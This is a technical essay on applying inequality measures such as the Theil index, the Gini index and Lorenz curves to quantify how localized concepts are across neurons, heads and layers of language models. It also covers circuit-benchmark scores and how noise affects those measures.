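The Theil index, the mean log deviation and half the squared coefficient of variation are all cases of one formula, which Bellù and Liberati (2006), in *Describing Income Inequality*, explain step by step. In terms of shares, it is

E(α) = [(1/N) Σ (Np)^α − 1] / (α(α − 1)).

Np is a unit's share divided by the average share, so it equals 1 for every unit when the shares are equal. Setting α to 2 gives half the squared coefficient of variation. The formula would divide by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, but its limit is the mean log deviation at 0 and the Theil index at 1.

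The parameter α controls which part of the profile matters most. Suppose five heads have shares of 40, 31, 18, 10 and 1 per cent, and a very small amount of effect moves either from the 40 to the 31 or from the 10 to the 1. Half the squared coefficient of variation falls equally in both cases, because its change depends on the difference between the two shares, which is nine points in each pair. The Theil index falls nine times as much in the second case as in the first, because its change depends on the ratio of the shares. The mean log deviation falls 124 times as much in the second case. The Gini index falls equally in both, because its change depends on how many places apart the heads are in the ranking, and both pairs are neighbours.

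The mean log deviation is a bad match for attribution data because it reacts strongly to the smallest shares, which are often just measurement error. Suppose we add a fifth head to the 70/10/10/10 example. The mean log deviation is 1.69 if the head's share is 0.01 per cent and 2.61 if it is 0.0001 per cent, although no ablation experiment could tell these two shares apart. The Theil index is 0.67 in both cases.

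If the fifth head has no effect, the mean log deviation is undefined, since it requires the logarithm of zero. This makes it unusable for most networks, because many learned features have no effect on a given concept. Researchers who set negative effects to zero add to the number of units with no effect.

Bellù and Liberati consider the Theil index undefined at zero too, and rate its appeal as low for that reason. This seems too harsh, because p ln p goes to zero as p does, so an inactive unit can be counted as contributing nothing. Their own example supports this. When one of five people has all the income and the zeros are replaced by tiny amounts, the Theil index is 1.609, which is ln 5. The mean log deviation is 15.294, but this value depends on the tiny amounts chosen.

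The Atkinson measures are transformations of the generalized entropy measures (*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*). When ε = ½, the Atkinson index ranks profiles the same way as E(½). When ε = 1, it equals 1 − exp(−mean log deviation). That value is 0.35 for the four heads, but it is 1 if any unit has a share of zero.

### Which measures pass the axioms

All ten measures satisfy anonymity and scale invariance because they depend only on the shares, not on which unit has which share. They differ on the other two axioms. In the table, "copying" means replacing every unit with k identical units that split its share.

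| Measure | Transfer principle | Replication invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Pass: a transfer narrows the gaps between shares | Pass: copying leaves the Lorenz curve unchanged |
| Entropy, reversed | Pass: p ln p is a convex function | Fail: copying raises H by ln k |
| 1 − H/ln N | Pass: N stays fixed, so only H changes | Fail: H and ln N both rise by ln k, which changes their ratio |
| Theil index | Pass: N stays fixed, so only H changes | Pass: H and ln N both rise by ln k, which leaves their difference unchanged |
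| Mean log deviation | Pass if no share is zero; otherwise undefined | Pass if no share is zero: it is an average over units |
| Half the squared coefficient of variation | Pass: squaring is convex | Pass: it is an average over units |
| Atkinson index | Pass for ε between 0 and 1; from 1 up, one zero share fixes the index at 1 | Pass: it depends on an average over units |
| Hoyer measure | Pass: it rises with Σp² | Fail: the "− 1" in the denominator doesn't grow with √N |
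| Sum of squared shares | Pass: squaring is convex | Fail: copying divides it by k |
| Top-k share | Weak version only: transfers within the top k, or within the rest, change nothing | Fail for a fixed k; pass for a fixed fraction, such as the top tenth |

The Theil index, the Gini index, half the squared coefficient of variation and the Atkinson index with ε below 1 all satisfy the four axioms, so they also meet the six criteria of Hurley and Rickard.

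Readers of their paper might conclude otherwise, because their table marks a version of Shannon entropy as failing all six. That version squares the effects before computing the shares, and it rises as the effects become more even, which is the wrong direction for a sparsity measure. (The table also marks it as failing Scaling. This must be a mistake, because the formula divides by the total, so rescaling the effects can't change the result.)

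### Comparing models of different sizes

Suppose half the units in a network share a concept equally and the other half have none of it:

| Units | Theil | Gini | 1 − H/ln N | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.151 | 0.325 |
| 100 of 200 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.315 |
| 500,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.293 |

By normalized entropy, the concept is three times as localized in the smallest network as in the largest. The Hoyer measure also changes with network size, but much less, and levels off near 0.29.

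Chisholm (2026) explains the drift in *The Usefulness of Evenness*. Ecologists use H/ln N to describe how evenly individuals are divided among species. If every species is copied k times, the ratio becomes (H + ln k)/(ln N + ln k). As k grows, ln k dominates the numerator and denominator, so the ratio approaches 1 however uneven the original community was. The reversed version used for localization therefore approaches 0.

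The drift can distort comparisons between models. A concept that occupies half of 100 units scores 0.151, but to get the same score it would have to occupy a quarter of 10,000 units or an eighth of 1,000,000. A lower normalized score for refusal in a larger model could therefore mean that the model organizes refusal differently or just that it has more units. Multiplying each score by its own ln N gives the Theil index, which doesn't have this problem.

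Ecologists have had the same difficulty with real data. A meta-analysis of 54 forest studies found that evenness predicted productivity better than the number of species did, but it measured evenness by H/ln N. Chisholm warns that this measure could introduce hidden effects of species number whenever the plots differ in how many species they have.

Normalized entropy still has defenders. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, shows the drift in a table, where H/ln N rises from 0.5 with four species to 0.89 with 512 although the effective number is always half the total. Jost nevertheless argues that a relative measure, one that describes how close a community is to the extremes possible for its size, shouldn't be replication invariant. Chisholm offers a test for choosing between the two views, which works equally well with the effects of attention heads:

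| Effects | Theil | 1 − H/ln N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 1, 1, 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1 and 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.99 |

The Theil index gives the first two profiles the same score because half the heads account for nearly all of the effect in both. Normalized entropy groups the first with the third because a single head dominates in both. Normalized entropy is more useful for someone who hopes to remove refusal by deleting one head, but the largest head's share of the effect would be a more direct measure.

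No measure that satisfies both replication invariance and the transfer principle can have the same maximum for every N. Suppose one of ten units has all of the concept's effect. Copying every unit gives two such units out of twenty, and replication invariance requires the same score. Moving all the effect into one of those two must then raise the score, by the transfer principle. The maximum for twenty units is therefore higher than the maximum for ten. Normalized entropy and the Hoyer measure fail replication invariance because their maximum is 1 for every N.

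A range from 0 to 1 also doesn't guarantee sensible values in between. Kvålseth (2015), in *Evenness indices once again*, considers profiles on a straight line between equal shares and one unit having everything. With five units, the midpoint is 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, and Kvålseth argues that an index should be 0.5 there. The reversed normalized entropy is only 0.24. With four units, the profile 70/10/10/10 is 60 per cent of the way from equal shares to one unit having everything, but its reversed normalized entropy is 0.32. The Gini index divided by its maximum gives exactly 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing by the maximum removes the Gini index's replication invariance, though the effect is tiny when N is large.

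Replication invariance isn't among the five properties Kvålseth considers necessary, and others might not measure the midpoint by straight-line distance. Still, readers should check the profile before interpreting a normalized score of 0.3 as "mostly distributed".

### Effective numbers

The Theil index is easier to interpret after converting it into an effective number. Rearranging the earlier formula for the effective number gives

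Theil = ln(N / exp(H)).

The exponential of the negative Theil index, exp(−Theil) = exp(H)/N, is the effective fraction of units that carry the concept. A Theil index of 0.69 corresponds to half the units, 2.30 to a tenth and 4.61 to a hundredth. For the four heads, the fraction is 2.56/4, or 64 per cent. Chisholm recommends this ratio to ecologists, who call it Hill evenness.

The participation ratio has a similar link to the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The mean share is 1/N, and the variance of the shares is Σp²/N − 1/N². Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives

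CV² = N Σp² − 1,

where CV is the coefficient of variation. Solving for 1/Σp² gives

participation ratio = N / (1 + CV²).

For 70/10/10/10, CV² is 1.08 and the participation ratio is 4/2.08, or 1.92.

Both effective numbers belong to a family that *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* writes as

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Ecologists call these Hill numbers and economists call them Hannah–Kay indices. At q = 0 the measure counts every unit with a nonzero share, and its limit at q = 1 is exp(H). At q = 2 it is the participation ratio, which political scientists use to count the effective number of parties in a country. As q grows, small units matter less, and in the limit only the largest share counts. The four heads give 4, 2.56 and 1.92 for q of 0, 1 and 2, and 1.43 in the limit of large q.

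These numbers grow in proportion to the size of the network. If several separate systems have the same effective number and equal weight, pooling them multiplies that number by the number of systems, a property that *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity* calls the replication principle. Two copies of the four heads therefore have 5.12 effective heads instead of 2.56. Dividing by N cancels this growth, which explains how an inequality measure can be built from each effective number:

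E(α) = [(N / D_α)^(α−1) − 1] / (α(α − 1)).

When α is 2, the generalized entropy index equals N/(2 × participation ratio) − 1/2. If a study reports N and either the effective number or the matching inequality measure, readers can calculate the other.

### Splitting the Theil index by layer

A network's units come in groups, such as the neurons in each layer, and a single score doesn't show whether a concept is concentrated in a few layers or in a few neurons within every layer. Economists face the same problem when they ask how much of a country's inequality lies between its regions rather than within them.

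An inequality measure is additively decomposable if it equals a weighted sum of the inequality within each group plus a contribution from the differences between the groups' means. In *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, Shorrocks (1980) showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the scale-invariant measures with this property form a one-parameter family called generalized entropy, which includes the Theil index.

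To derive the split for the Theil index, first write it as Σ p ln(Np), which equals ln N − H because the shares add up to 1. Let layer g have N_g units and a total share P_g. For a unit in that layer,

Np = (N P_g / N_g) × (N_g p / P_g).

The first factor compares the layer's average unit with the network's average unit. The second compares the unit with the average in its own layer. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and adding up over all units gives

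Theil = Σ P_g ln(N P_g / N_g) + Σ P_g T_g,

where T_g is the Theil index within layer g. The first sum is the between-layer term and the second is the within-layer term. A layer with no share of the concept contributes nothing to either.

Suppose a network has ten layers of ten units, and 50 units share a concept equally. If they fill five layers, each of those layers has a fifth of the concept but only a tenth of the units. The Theil index's between-layer term is then 5 × 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.693, and its within-layer term is 0. If instead every layer has five active units, the between-layer term is 0 because all layers have equal shares. The within-layer term is 0.693 because half the units in each layer hold all of that layer's share. Both networks have the same Theil total and the same Gini index, 0.50. But retraining five layers could reach the whole concept in the first network and only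 half of it in the second.

The split also clarifies an earlier comparison between two groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons in six different layers make the model follow "an" with a vowel, and 28 neurons in layer 18 are involved in addition. If each group shares its effect equally, the Theil index over the model's 458,752 MLP neurons divides like this:

| | Total | Between layers | Within layers |
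|---|---|---|---|
| Six neurons for "an" | 11.24 | 1.67 | 9.57 |
| 28 neurons for addition | 9.70 | 3.47 | 6.24 |

The behaviour with "an" is more localized among neurons, while addition is more localized among layers. Showing this took two calculations with the Gini index, but a single Theil calculation covers both levels. When all layers are the same size, its between-layer term equals the Theil index calculated with layers as the units.

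The other generalized entropy measures can also be split into within-layer and between-layer parts, but their weights are less convenient than the Theil index's. Suppose two layers of equal size carry 90 and 10 per cent of a concept. The Theil index weights the inequality within each layer by its share of the concept, 0.9 and 0.1. The mean log deviation weights each layer by its fraction of the units, so both get 0.5 even though one carries nine times as much of the concept. For half the squared coefficient of variation, the weights are 1.62 and 0.02, which don't add up to 1.

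This kind of split requires every unit to belong to exactly one group. It works for neurons or heads grouped by layer, but not for directions that span several layers.

### Why the Gini index doesn't split cleanly

The Gini index adds up the gaps between all pairs of units, including pairs from different layers. In the network where every layer has five active units, the index is 0.50, but only a tenth of the total gap comes from pairs in the same layer. The usual decomposition therefore gives 0.05 within layers, and it gives 0 between them because the layers have equal totals. The remaining 0.45, or 90 per cent of the index, goes into a third term, which economists call overlap, even though all the concentration is within layers. Overlap arises because the shares in different layers cover the same range.

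This problem can't be solved by choosing better weights. Suppose a network has two layers of three units each. The effects in layer B are always 3, 3 and 3, while those in layer A vary but always add up to 15:

| Effects in layer A | Gini, layer A | Gini, both layers | Theil, layer A | Theil, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 9 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1, 7, 7 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
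| 2, 3, 10 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In the first two rows, the layers have the same sizes, means and Gini indices, but the Gini index for the whole network differs. So no formula can compute the overall index from those numbers alone. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) showed that any measure that can be computed from each group's size, mean and inequality must be a monotonic transformation of an additively decomposable measure, so the two always rank profiles in the same order. The Atkinson index is such a transformation, but the Gini index isn't.

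From the second row to the third, concentration in layer A rises from 0.27 to 0.36 and layer B doesn't change, but the overall Gini index falls. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes this as a failure of subgroup consistency and traces it to the overlap term. It could easily mislead someone who trains a model to concentrate refusal within one layer and tracks progress with the overall Gini index. The Theil index can't fall in this way as long as the layers' sizes and total shares stay fixed, because its between-layer term and its weights then stay fixed too.

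### Gini and entropy over a model's vocabulary

Researchers often compute several of these measures and then choose among them, as Liu and Deng did when studying whether sparse autoencoder features promote coherent clusters of words. Their units are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They multiply the vector that a feature adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to score how strongly the feature promotes each token. Concentrated scores mean that the feature promotes only a few tokens, but they don't show where in the network the feature's concept is located.

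Liu and Deng defined 23 candidate metrics. The metrics of concentration include entropy, the Gini index, the coefficient of variation, and the fraction of all positive scores that belongs to the top tokens. Others describe the tokens themselves, such as how similar their spellings are. They compared how the metrics rank the features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and found distinct clusters of highly correlated metrics, so many of the candidates were largely redundant.

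The three retained measures are similarity of spelling, similarity of the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the model), and entropy over the top 100 tokens. The average absolute rank correlation between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, where 1 would mean identical or exactly reversed rankings. This selection is a reasonable way to avoid redundancy. But only entropy measures concentration, so these correlations aren't evidence about how closely entropy and the Gini index agree.

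Liu and Deng compute the Gini index from the scores themselves but apply softmax before computing entropy, so their entropy changes when every score is multiplied by the same number. For four tokens with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the Gini index is 0.25 and the effective number of tokens (the exponential of the entropy) is 2.5. Doubling every score leaves the Gini index unchanged but reduces the effective number to 1.3.

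The cutoffs they use for "low" entropy show how much this can matter. Each is the median in one representative layer, and converting it to an effective number makes it easier to read:

| Model | Entropy cutoff, tokens a feature promotes | Effective tokens | Entropy cutoff, tokens that activate a feature | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.61 | 1.8 | 4.6048 | 99.96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 | 1.7 | 4.6050 | 99.98 |
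| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.91 | 18.4 | 4.5976 | 99.2 |

The maximum entropy over 100 tokens is 4.6052, so a feature can meet the "low entropy" criterion for the tokens that activate it even if its profile is almost perfectly even. This is probably because Liu and Deng normalize a feature's vector before scoring the tokens it promotes, but not before scoring the tokens that activate it. Smaller scores make the softmax output more even. They mention that entropy also clusters near its maximum for promoted tokens if they leave out the normalization.

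Restricting the profile to the top 100 tokens can hide how localized a feature is. If a feature promotes exactly 100 tokens equally in a vocabulary of 100,000, the Theil index over those 100 tokens is 0, the value for a fully distributed feature. Over the whole vocabulary the index is 6.9, because the feature affects only a thousandth of the tokens.

Together, the three criteria pick out features that affect the output. Removing a feature that met all three changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with at most 0.13 for features of similar size that met none. However, the experiment tested the criteria in combination, so it doesn't show whether entropy was a better choice than the Gini index.

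## When the measures disagree, and what that does to a verdict

Two measures can satisfy all four axioms and still rank two profiles in opposite orders. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example with six incomes, which we can treat as the effects of six attention heads. The effects are 4, 5, 6, 7, 14 and 16 in the first profile and 3.4, 6, 6.1, 6.5, 14 and 16 in the second. Both add up to 52. The Gini index is 0.282 for the first and 0.280 for the second, which makes the first slightly more localized. The Atkinson index with ε = 1 is 0.127 for the first and 0.132 for the second, which reverses the order.

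### Lorenz dominance

This happens because the Lorenz curves cross. The running totals are 4, 9, 15, 22, 36 and 52 in the first profile, and 3.4, 9.4, 15.5, 22, 36 and 52 in the second. The second curve is lower than the first after one head, higher after two and three, and identical from four heads on.

If one curve is below the other somewhere and never above it, economists say that the upper curve Lorenz-dominates the lower one. Every measure with the four basic properties then gives the profile with the lower curve a higher localization score. *Mean-Spread-Preserving Transformations* (Aaberge, 2003) sets out the theorem behind this. One curve dominates another exactly when a series of transfers from larger units to smaller ones turns the less equal profile into the more equal one. By the transfer principle, each transfer lowers the score. The other three properties make the profiles comparable.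 Anonymity lets us sort the units, scale invariance lets us divide by the total, and replication invariance lets us compare four heads with six by copying both sets until each has twelve.

For example, the running totals are 10, 20, 30 and 100 per cent for the profile 70/10/10/10, and 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent for 50/30/10/10. The first curve is never above the second, so all these measures rank the first profile as more localized. When both profiles have the same number of units, replication invariance isn't needed, so entropy, the Hoyer measure and the sum of squared shares also give this ranking. The top-k share can rank the two profiles equally but never in the opposite order.

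If the curves cross, some measures will disagree. *Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2023) describes a family of Gini-type measures, each a weighted average of the gap between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve. The ordinary Gini index weights the gap equally everywhere. A measure that puts nearly all its weight where the first curve is lower will rank the first profile as more localized, and one that puts it where the second curve is lower will do the opposite, even though both satisfy the four axioms.

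### Which units a measure weights most

Economists often want an inequality measure to change more with transfers among the poor than among the rich. Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a version of this in 1976, in which a transfer across a fixed income gap should change the measure more when the giver and receiver have lower incomes. The Theil index and the Atkinson measures have this property, called transfer sensitivity. Half the squared coefficient of variation is the borderline case, since it changes by the same amount at every income level.

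In 1987 Anthony Shorrocks and James Foster showed that transfer sensitivity can resolve some disagreements between measures. When two Lorenz curves cross once, every transfer-sensitive measure ranks the profile whose curve is higher at the bottom as more equal, provided its coefficient of variation is no larger than the other's. The first six-head profile meets these conditions, so the Theil and Atkinson indices both rank it as more equal. The Gini index can rank the profiles differently because it isn't transfer-sensitive in this sense.

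The Gini index instead weights each unit's share by its rank. Gastwirth's *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes* uses a form in which the i-th smallest of n units has weight 2i − n − 1. With 100 units, the weights rise in steps of 2 from −99 for the smallest unit to 99 for the largest, and the index is the sum of each share times its weight, divided by 100. The effect of a small transfer therefore depends on how many places apart the two units are in the ranking. A transfer from the largest unit to the smallest has the greatest effect, and one from the largest to the median has about half as much.

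Gastwirth uses this to dispute a common claim, going back to the economist Anthony Atkinson in 1970, that the Gini index is most sensitive to the middle of the distribution. The two sides are partly comparing different things. For a fixed gap in income, a transfer passes more people where incomes are crowded together, which is usually near the middle. In a neural network, most units have almost no effect on a given concept, so the crowding is at the bottom. Two units with tiny, nearly equal shares may be thousands of ranks apart, while the two largest units are adjacent in rank even if one has ten times the share of the other.

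Measures that emphasize the smallest units are a poor match for editing, which usually starts with the largest. Transfer-sensitive measures aren't obviously better, since economists designed transfer sensitivity to emphasize the low end of a distribution too.

### One large unit or fifty equal ones

Suppose two networks have 100 units each. In profile P, one unit has 50 per cent of the concept and the other 99 share the rest equally, so each has about 0.5 per cent. In profile B, 50 units have 2 per cent each and the other 50 have nothing.

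| Measure | P | B | More localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a nonzero share | 100 | 50 | B |
| Atkinson index, ε = ½ | 0.40 | 0.50 | B |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.50 | B, barely |
| Theil index | 1.61 | 0.69 | P |
| exp(H) | 19.9 | 50 | P |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 50 | P |
| Largest share | 50% | 2% | P |

The Gini index hardly distinguishes the two profiles because it weights units by rank, so the largest unit's weight is 99 however far ahead of the others it is. In P, half the effect has a weight of 99 and the other half has an average weight of −1, which gives 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 1 = 49. In B, the active units have weights of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99, which average 50. Dividing by 100 gives a Gini index of 0.49 for P and 0.50 for B.

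P's Theil index is 1.61. Its largest unit has 50 times the average share and contributes 0.5 × ln 50, or 1.96, while the other 99 units together contribute −0.34. B's index is ln 2, or 0.69, as it is whenever half the units share a concept equally.

The measures also differ widely in how much they respond to a change in the profile. If 10 percentage points move from P's largest unit to one of the small ones, the largest share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The Gini index falls only from 0.490 to 0.488, while the Theil index falls from 1.61 to 1.38 and the participation ratio rises from 4.0 to 5.8. Someone who relied on the Gini index could easily miss this change, which matters a great deal for an edit.

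Even within the entropy family of measures, the verdict for the same network depends on the parameter α. B is more localized when α is below about 0.6, and P is more localized when α is above that.

Song and Sun use a coefficient, adapted from work by Buhong Zheng, to measure how much two curves conflict. It is the area between the curves where their usual order is reversed, divided by the total area between them. A value of 0 means one curve dominates, and ½ means the reversed area is as large as the rest. For P and B it is 0.485. By Zheng's theorem, Gini-type measures are guaranteed to agree with the ordinary Gini index here only if their largest weight is no more than about 1.06 times their smallest. So weighting one end of the profile even slightly more than the other can change the ranking.

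Aaberge describes two ways to rank Lorenz curves that cross. One accumulates the area under the curve starting from the smallest units, and the other accumulates the area above it starting from the largest. Starting from the smallest, B is more localized at every point. Starting from the largest, P is more localized until the calculation has covered about 86 of the 100 units, and then B overtakes it very slightly, so this method gives no ranking. Someone editing the network would start from the largest units, although a welfare economist might have good reason to start from the smallest.

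### Removal curves

A removal curve plots the share of the effect removed against the number of units removed, starting with the units that have the largest effects. If the units' effects are additive, it is the same as the concentration curve used for markets.

| Share of the effect to remove | Units in P | Units in B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 13 |
| 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 66% | 33 | 33 |
| 80% | 61 | 40 |
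| 95% | 91 | 48 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 |

P is far easier to edit if the aim is only to weaken a behaviour, but B is easier if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge almost completely, though neither edit is small in that case. No single score computed from the profiles can show which network is easier to edit, because the answer depends on the aim.

This reversal can't happen when two networks have the same number of units and their Lorenz curves don't cross. The removal curve is then the Lorenz curve read from the other end, so the more localized network never needs more units than the other, whatever the target.

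The practical rule is therefore to plot the curves before computing a score. If they don't cross, any standard measure will put them in the right order. If they do cross, a single number is still useful when the task determines which part of the curve matters. Someone who can change at most ten units should report the share removed by the top ten, and someone who has to remove 95 per cent should report the number of units that takes. If the task sets neither a limit on units nor a removal target, it's better to publish the curve.

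All the counts in the table assume that effects add up, so that deleting 25 units that each carry 2 per cent of the concept removes half of it. Self-repair breaks this assumption and can also put the units in the wrong order. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found this for the heads in GPT-2 Small that choose the right name to complete a sentence. Patching the main heads while the rest of the network responded normally had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, so an editor using these numbers would have started with the backups. When the researchers also averaged over experiments that held some later components at their normal values, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

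Removing more units can undo the damage from removing fewer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a toy logical circuit with three components in which removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing a particular pair does not. This can happen when two components cancel each other out. For a planned edit, researchers should therefore measure the removal curve by ablating the top unit, then the top two together, and so on, instead of adding up the effects of removing each unit separately.

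### Areas under the curve in circuit benchmarks

Researchers who study circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, already measure curves like these. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Given a circuit, they replace the activations outside it with those from a second prompt and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. They call this faithfulness and define it as

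f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is a difference in logits between two answers and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

They measure f at ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections, then summarize the curve with two areas:

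- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better.

Averaging over sizes avoids having to choose an arbitrary cutoff for what belongs in the circuit. But it also gives every size equal weight, as the Gini index does. If effects are nonnegative and add up, and the circuit takes the largest of N equal-sized units first, the two areas are simply

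CPR = (1 + G)/2 and CMD = (1 − G)/2,

where G is the Gini index. CPR is then 0.745 for P and 0.750 for B, so it also makes B very slightly more localized.

In real models, CPR and CMD can disagree because f can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. The extra performance improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. Mueller and colleagues intended this difference, since CPR is for finding components that help with a task, while CMD is for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that get in the way.

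*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. One method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. These scores can't describe the same curve, because CMD must be at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1, which is 1.43. The method must have produced different circuits for the two measures, so combining its best scores would wrongly suggest that one circuit achieved both.

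Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to weighting all circuit sizes equally. In CPR and CMD, the step from 1 to 2 per cent of the network counts as much as the step from 50 to 51 per cent, even though nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by then. Their circuit recognition score instead averages the curve over the logarithm of circuit size and caps values at 1. Going from one unit to two then matters as much as going from 50 to 100. Over sizes from 1 to 100 units, P scores about 0.60 and B about 0.34, so P ranks well ahead of B, although CPR ranks it second.

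They found a similar reversal between two real curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. On one curve, even the smallest circuits recovered much of the behaviour. On the other, the score stayed at zero until the circuit contained about 1 per cent of the available components, then rose above the full model's score.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
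|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The early curve is clearly better for someone looking for a small circuit. But using the logarithm is still a choice about which sizes matter, and it would be a bad choice for someone who has to remove 95 per cent of a concept from the network.

Another problem with using these benchmarks to plan edits is that faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when the rest of the network is disrupted, whereas an editor disrupts the circuit and leaves the rest alone. The two measurements can favour different methods, although their curves would be identical if effects added up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Matryoshka Attribution, on 15 combinations of model and task. The earlier method had better faithfulness in 8, but removing the circuits found by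 the newer method did more damage to the behaviour in 12.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured both recovery and removal for 16 prompts written like simple children's stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough to recover at least 95 per cent of the model's prediction. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reached that level, but removing the same 20 neurons cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for only 11 prompts. For some of the other prompts, a small circuit could reproduce the prediction, but the rest of the network could still produce much of it alone. Measuring only recovery would have made those predictions look easier to remove than they were.

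## Noise, baselines and what counts as a high score

After researchers take absolute values, random error gives even units unrelated to the concept a positive share of the total. These shares are unequal, so a Gini index of 0 is almost never the right baseline.

### What pure noise scores

Suppose no unit has any effect, and each measurement is an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The Gini index is the average gap between two randomly chosen units, divided by twice the mean. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum, so if μ is the average absolute error,

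G = (average of the larger of two) / μ − 1.

For two errors a and b, the larger absolute value is (|a + b| + |a − b|) / 2. Both a + b and a − b are Gaussian with standard deviation √2 σ, so the larger absolute value is √2 μ on average. This gives G = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

For squared errors, the gap is |a² − b²| = |a + b| · |a − b|. The two factors are independent and each averages √2 μ, so the gap averages 2μ², which is 4σ²/π. Dividing by twice the mean squared error, 2σ², gives 2/π, or about 0.64.

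| Measure, for many units of pure noise | Absolute values | Squared values |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Theil index | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| exp(H), as a fraction of N | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Participation ratio, as a fraction of N | 0.64 | 0.33 |

None of these values depends on σ, so using more prompts makes the errors smaller but leaves their Gini index at 0.41. The squared column also matches the values given earlier for a concept direction on random axes, because the coordinates of a random direction are very nearly Gaussian.

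*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* uses the rule of thumb that a Gini index above 0.6 is good. This rule doesn't work for squared effects. It was more reasonable for the unsquared effects in that paper, where randomly rotated subspaces scored 0.32 to 0.39.

The numbers in the table apply when every unit has the same amount of error. If half the units have ten times as much error as the other half, noise produces a score of 0.62 even with absolute values. Errors could easily differ this much when a profile mixes large MLP blocks with small attention heads.

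### Ten real units among ten thousand

Noise can also swamp a real effect. Suppose a network has 10,000 units, of which ten have a true effect of 1 and the rest have none. Each measurement has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.01. These are excellent measurements, because the real effects are a hundred times as large as the typical error. The scores are still badly wrong unless the effects are squared:

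| Measure | True value | Measured, absolute effects | Measured, squared effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.999 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| exp(H) | 10 | 5,100 | 24 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 730 | 12 |

The average absolute error is only 0.008, but 9,990 such errors add up to 80, while the ten real effects add up to 10. Noise therefore makes up 89 per cent of the total. The participation ratio on absolute effects is the squared total, 90², divided by the sum of squares, 11, which is about 730. The ratio is this high because noise multiplies the total by nine but hardly changes the sum of squares.

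When the effects are squared first, each inactive unit adds only 0.0001 on average. Together they add 1 to the 10 from the real units, so the participation ratio is about 11²/10, or 12.

The problem gets worse as networks grow. With 100,000 units and the same ten real effects, the true Gini index rises to 0.9999, but the measured one falls to 0.42. A researcher comparing the two networks could conclude that the concept is more distributed in the larger one, although it occupies ten units in both.

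However, squaring the effects can make a concept look more localized than it is. Suppose another 1,000 units have a true effect of 0.05 each. Together they account for 50 of the total effect of 60. The true participation ratio is 288, but the ratio measured on squared effects is only 18. If effects are additive, an editor who relied on that ratio and deleted the top 18 units would remove about 17 per cent of the concept.

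A cutoff can work better if researchers know the size of the error. Ignoring everything below 0.04, which is four standard deviations of the error, would keep the ten strong units, about 84 per cent of the weak ones and, on average, fewer than one inactive unit. It would also discard most real effects well below 0.04, so researchers should report the cutoff with the score.

Another option is to measure each effect twice and multiply the two independent measurements together instead of squaring one. The two measurements could come from separate halves of the prompts. Where there is no real signal, the products are as often negative as positive, so they average to zero. In the example with ten real units, the total would average 10 instead of 11. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* for the participation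 ratio of directions ranked by variance, but the idea carries over to squared effects.

### When there are only a few units

The Gini index has an upper limit of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of components it is computed over. For neurons, N is so large that the limit is close to 1, but for layers the limit is 0.92 in a 12-layer model and 0.97 in a 32-layer model.

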